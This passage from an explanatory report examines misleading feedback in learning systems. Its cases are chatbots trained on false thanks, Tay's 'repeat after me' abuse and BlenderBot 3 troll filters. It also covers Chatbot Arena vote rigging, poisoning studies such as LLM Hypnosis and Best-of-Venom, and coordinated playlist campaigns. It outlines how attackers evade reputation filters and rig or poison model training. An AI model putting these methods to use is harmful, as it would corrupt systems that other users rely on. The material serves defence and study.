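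The stricter program ignored thanks for effort. On recorded reactions, it mistook only 1% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks but then declined as well. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline. In another experiment, runs that learned from even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks.

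Even a program that reads customers' reactions perfectly can't tell whether a request succeeded if the customers don't know. In a second simulation, the model worked in customer service, where customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether their requests had gone through. Many sincerely thanked the model after it had failed, and only 20% of the conversations that the program accepted had succeeded. Over 30 days, the share of tasks that the larger of the two models completed fell from 23% to 4%. Misleading thanks did not cause all of the decline, because the same model's share also fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes, most of which came from one type of task.

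The models were small, the customers were simulated, and most of what the models learned in the shop was to complete a purchase. The results are therefore a better guide to how the failure can happen than to how often it happens in practice. They also show that the failure doesn't require users to adapt, because the simulated customers' habits stayed the same.

Real customers might change their opinions after a chat ends. A woman who finds out a week later that the chatbot never cancelled her flights may complain in her next conversation. Her complaint would give the company a late but accurate signal if the company could connect it with the earlier chat. She may also stop using the chatbot, in which case the company's only record of her opinion is her thank-you in that earlier chat.

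## Deliberate misuse of feedback, and the filters built against it

Some users poison a learning system by deliberately giving it misleading feedback to change what other people get. By contrast, a customer who thanks a chatbot for a failure misleads it by accident, and pupils who game a tutoring program aren't trying to change what others get. Developers have built filters to detect hostile users, but an honest user with unusual views can leave much the same feedback record as a troll.

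### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a 19-year-old, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was meant to learn from the people who talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, started offensive conversations with Tay, which soon posted racist and sexist tweets. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours of its release, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

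Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after the launch. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. PCWorld noted that he didn't explain how the attack worked.

Much of the deliberate misuse was simple. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a "repeat after me" game in which it repeated whatever a user told it to. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who turned to the game after Tay declined to comment when he or she tried to get an antisemitic remark out of it. The Verge reported, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that it had searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. The copied tweets are not evidence of learning, since Tay would have posted them even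 if it had learned nothing.

There is much less evidence that Tay picked up abuse and used it with other people. BuzzFeed News and another account in the AI Incident Database say that it did. The usual example is a reply in which Tay brought up Hitler when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* objects that a few illogical replies out of nearly 100,000 tweets are weak evidence. Tay might have learned the association from hostile users or had it before the launch. Another blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), first said that Tay had reused text inserted by trolls, then withdrew the claim after a search for examples found none. It also suggested that some pictures in the press may have come from the trolls themselves and left out the "repeat after me" prompt.

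Tay was therefore an observed attack, but it is weak evidence of poisoned learning. Treiman and colleagues, among others, still cite it as a case of users training a chatbot to be racist. The remedy depends on whether Tay copied the abuse or learned it. Microsoft could have stopped the copying by removing the game or checking Tay's tweets before posting them. If Tay had learned the abuse, Microsoft would also have had to find the hostile conversations in Tay's training data.

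### Hostile users of BlenderBot 3

Meta collected much better records when it put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults in August 2022. Visitors could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that the chatbot would train on this data in large batches, not during conversations, so the team could study the effect on safety before releasing a new version.

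In an early sample, paid raters judged 31% of the visitors' messages to be bad. They judged 42% of those bad messages, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Xu, Ju and colleagues later analysed 227,637 conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) and reported that about 30% of participants were adversarial or sent toxic messages. Their main definition counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so one flag was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages. They call this split relatively arbitrary.

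People who were hostile in conversation often gave honest feedback. The table shows how often paid raters considered a reply good, depending on how the user had reacted to it.

| User's reaction to the reply | Rated good, standard conversations | Rated good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
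| Marked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

The replies that hostile users liked were better than the ones they ignored, though by a smaller margin than in standard conversations. If these users had rated replies to sabotage the chatbot, the replies they liked should have been worse. Hostile users' complaints about off-topic and nonsensical replies matched the raters' judgement at least as often as other users' complaints did. A developer who discarded everything from people who swear at a chatbot would lose a lot of usable feedback.

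The table also shows how much honest people disagree. Even in standard conversations, the raters saw nothing wrong with more than half of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical. This disagreement was there from the start and can occur without anyone adapting.

The amount of hostility depended on who visited the site. Before the release, Meta attracted a few users with advertisements, and they were much less hostile than those who came after the press coverage. BuzzFeed News reports that Microsoft had released bots similar to Tay in China and Japan without a comparable attack. A rise in false feedback after publicity may therefore come from new users, while existing users behave as before.

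### Telling helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, developed filters for such data. Their main idea is that a troll will usually mislead the system more than once, so a user's other labels help to show whether a doubtful one is honest. The most successful version works in four steps:

1. Split the labelled messages into several parts and train a model on all but one of them.
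2. Have the model predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every message has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.
3. Remove all the data from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
4. From the remaining users, remove the individual messages whose labels disagree with the predictions.

A softer version gives each label a score,

score = α*f* + (1 − α)*g*,

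where *f* is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose a user calls a message safe and the model gives that a probability of 0.3. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.55 if the user's other labels average 0.8, but only 0.25 if they average 0.2. The filter could then keep the label from the first user and discard the same label from the second.

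Ju and colleagues tested the filters mainly on simulated trolls. They took messages that paid workers had labelled as safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each invented user. Half of the users were trolls. Standard trolls reversed 80% of their labels. "Gaslight" trolls supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe. The table shows the error rate of a safety classifier trained on the resulting data.

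| Training method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Softer score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages eliminated most of the damage from standard trolls, but all four filters did worse than no filter against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of messages like theirs. Without such examples, the model has no evidence against the trolls' labels and may come to treat the honest labels as suspicious.

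Filtering produced only a small gain on real feedback. Xu and colleagues used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to BlenderBot 3 to train a reward model to classify replies as good or bad. Removing unreliable users raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on fewer than 23,000 labels from paid raters reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user feedback raised that to 89.2%. Either the filter missed most of the false feedback or, as the raters' judgements suggest, malice was not the main problem.

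These tests provide little evidence about whether the filters discard honest minority views. With no trolls present, three of the four filters raised the error rate by one or two points because they removed honest data. Ju and colleagues don't examine whose data it was. The accuracy test for the reward model also used only replies on which three paid raters agreed, so a filter could discard the feedback of everyone who disagreed with the majority on contested replies without lowering the measured accuracy.

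Suppose a community affectionately uses a word that most people consider an insult. Its members label messages with this word as safe, but the model, which learned from everyone else, predicts that they are unsafe. The members' labels then look like those of gaslight trolls. If the filter removes these labels, the next model will be even more confident that the word is always an insult.

### When past agreement misleads

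Instead of removing users, a developer could give each of them a weight. In an invented scheme, let *a* be the share of a user's past ratings that matched the majority's, and let

weight = 2*a* − 1, or 0 if that is negative.

Someone who always agrees with the majority has a weight of 1, while someone who rates answers as good or bad at random agrees half the time and has a weight of 0. Ordinary users agree 90% of the time, so each has a weight of 0.8. The table shows what happens in three disputes over whether an answer is good.

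| Dispute | Simple count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ordinary users against 6 careless trolls (20% past agreement) | trolls win 6–4 | ordinary users win 3.2–0 |
| 4 ordinary users against 4 patient attackers (95% past agreement) | 4–4 | attackers win 3.6–3.2 |
| 1 ordinary user against 3 dialect speakers (60% past agreement) | dialect speakers win 3–1 | ordinary user wins 0.8–0.6 |

The scheme works against the careless trolls, but the patient attackers defeat it by rating ordinary answers honestly until they each have a weight of 0.9, then lying about the one answer they care about. Their higher weights win them a vote that would otherwise be tied. Their records may improve afterwards, because the system treats their verdict as the majority's and counts the honest users as wrong.

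The dialect speakers rate honestly, but they often disagree with other users about how the chatbot should write, so each has a weight of only 0.2. When it answers in their dialect and gets it wrong, all three say so, but a single user who can't tell the difference outvotes them. The system can't tell from their records why they agree with other users only 60% of the time, because someone who rated a fifth of the answers carefully and the rest at random could have the same score.

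Comparing users with expert-checked answers instead of the majority, or giving them separate weights for each subject, would help the dialect speakers, but neither would stop the attackers, who pass every check until they lie. Limiting each account's influence would force the attackers to use more accounts. Using the median, as in the strategyproof methods discussed earlier, limits what one rater can gain by exaggerating but protects less well against many accounts acting together.

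### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a clear reason to cheat. The site hides the chatbots' names until people have voted, which should make it hard to favour one of them.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that hiding the models' names gives limited protection. They could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model wrote an answer. In an offline simulation of the site, an attacker who used this to vote consistently for or against a chosen model could change the rankings with roughly a thousand votes.

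In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) estimated that manipulation takes even less effort. Any particular model appears in only about 1% of the site's comparisons, so an attacker who waits for one model wastes most of their effort. But the site calculates all its ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also move the target's rank. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred false votes were enough to improve a model's position.

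Such a small number of votes can matter because neighbouring models are often nearly tied. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 5-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model 50.7% of the time. Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 comparisons against opponents of equal strength. About 150 extra wins would raise its win rate to 50.7%, enough to draw level with a rival 5 points ahead. The same votes would close only a small part of a 100-point gap.

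Both papers are demonstrations, and neither involved manipulating the live leaderboard. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already limited how often people could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. These measures make an attack harder, but they don't identify a real person who votes for her employer's chatbot.

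### False ratings that reach other users

False ratings in training data can change the model itself, unlike false votes on a leaderboard, which change only its rank. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, demonstrated this with language models trained on user feedback. The attacker was a single user who could only write prompts and give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After further training on this feedback, the models were more likely to give the attacker's preferred answers to other people. The researchers used the method to insert false facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news.

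The attack was demonstrated on research models, not observed on a company's chatbot. It shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can do more than make a model slightly friendlier or wordier. In a commercial system, one account's ratings would be a tiny part of the data, and the developer might filter them or combine them with paid annotators' judgements.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) falsified comparisons in the data used to train a reward model. Falsifying between 1% and 5% of the dataset was enough to make the resulting chatbot mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. This was also a demonstration, and it assumed that the attacker could place false comparisons in the dataset.

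Explicit feedback is scarce, so an attacker could supply 1% of it more easily than 1% of all the data a large company holds, which may be far out of reach. BlenderBot 3's visitors left 94,428 usable reactions in about three and a half months, so 1% would be fewer than 950. When a developer relies on rare signals such as thumbs up or down, each false one has more influence.

To defend against such attacks, a developer can limit how much any one account contributes, look for groups of accounts that praise the same unusual claim, and check the content of highly rated answers as well as the ratings. Testing the retrained model on a fixed set of questions can reveal some changes before release, but only if the questions cover the subject that the attacker chose. For BlenderBot 3x, the successor trained on user data, Xu and colleagues discarded positive examples from people who had written unsafe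 messages, though this would not stop an attacker who avoided such messages.

### Fans who reorder their playlists

Coordinated feedback can also come from ordinary users who are open about what they want. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of such efforts. Users in a group agree to change their data in the same way, so that the platform's model learns an association that serves the group.

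A simplified version of the theory shows why the group can be small. Suppose the group makes up a share α of the data and gives all its examples a recognisable pattern. A share ξ of everyone else's examples also happens to have that pattern. If the model learns the most common outcome for each pattern, the group is certain to determine the outcome when

α > (1 − α)ξ.

The group needs just under 0.1% of the data if one in every 1,000 other examples has the pattern, and about 9% if one in ten has it. A small group can thus have a large influence where the platform has little other evidence, and gaslight trolls are hard to filter for the same reason. Hardt and colleagues' experiments with tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés broadly matched their theory.

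Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) applied the idea to music in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*. They considered fans who add a little-known artist's song to their existing playlists and agree on where to place it. They tested this without actual fans, on a copy of a recommender that a music streaming company had made public. When the hypothetical fans controlled less than 0.01% of the training data, or fewer than 100 playlists in a million, the song received up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often in the data.

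*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) presents such campaigns as a way to counter imbalances of power and make recommendations fairer to emerging artists. Users can't change the model directly, so coordinating their data is one of the few ways they can influence it. The fans are real people using their own playlists. In the experiment, recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

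A platform could reply that other listeners expect recommendations to reflect what people like to hear, and that the fans chose the song's position to influence the model. The number of recommendations is also limited, so a song that gains some must take them from other songs, even if each loses only a few. If the method became common, artists with large, well-organised followings might benefit most, and record companies could pay people to pose as fans.

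Whether the campaign counts as poisoning depends on what adding a song to a playlist means. The fans want to change what other people hear, but their feedback is false only if adding a song is a claim that it goes well with the others. If it is just a choice about what to play, the fans have made that choice openly and may enjoy the result.

A filter based on past agreement would probably miss fans who coordinate to add a song to their playlists, because a fan who adds one song to a playlist of 100 leaves the other 99 unchanged. A filter that looked for many accounts making the same change would be more likely to detect them, along with paid promoters and people who had all just heard the song at a festival. To treat these groups differently, the platform would need to know more than their playlist changes, such as whether each account belongs to a different person and whether anyone paid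 that person. It would also have to publish a rule on which kinds of coordination it accepts.
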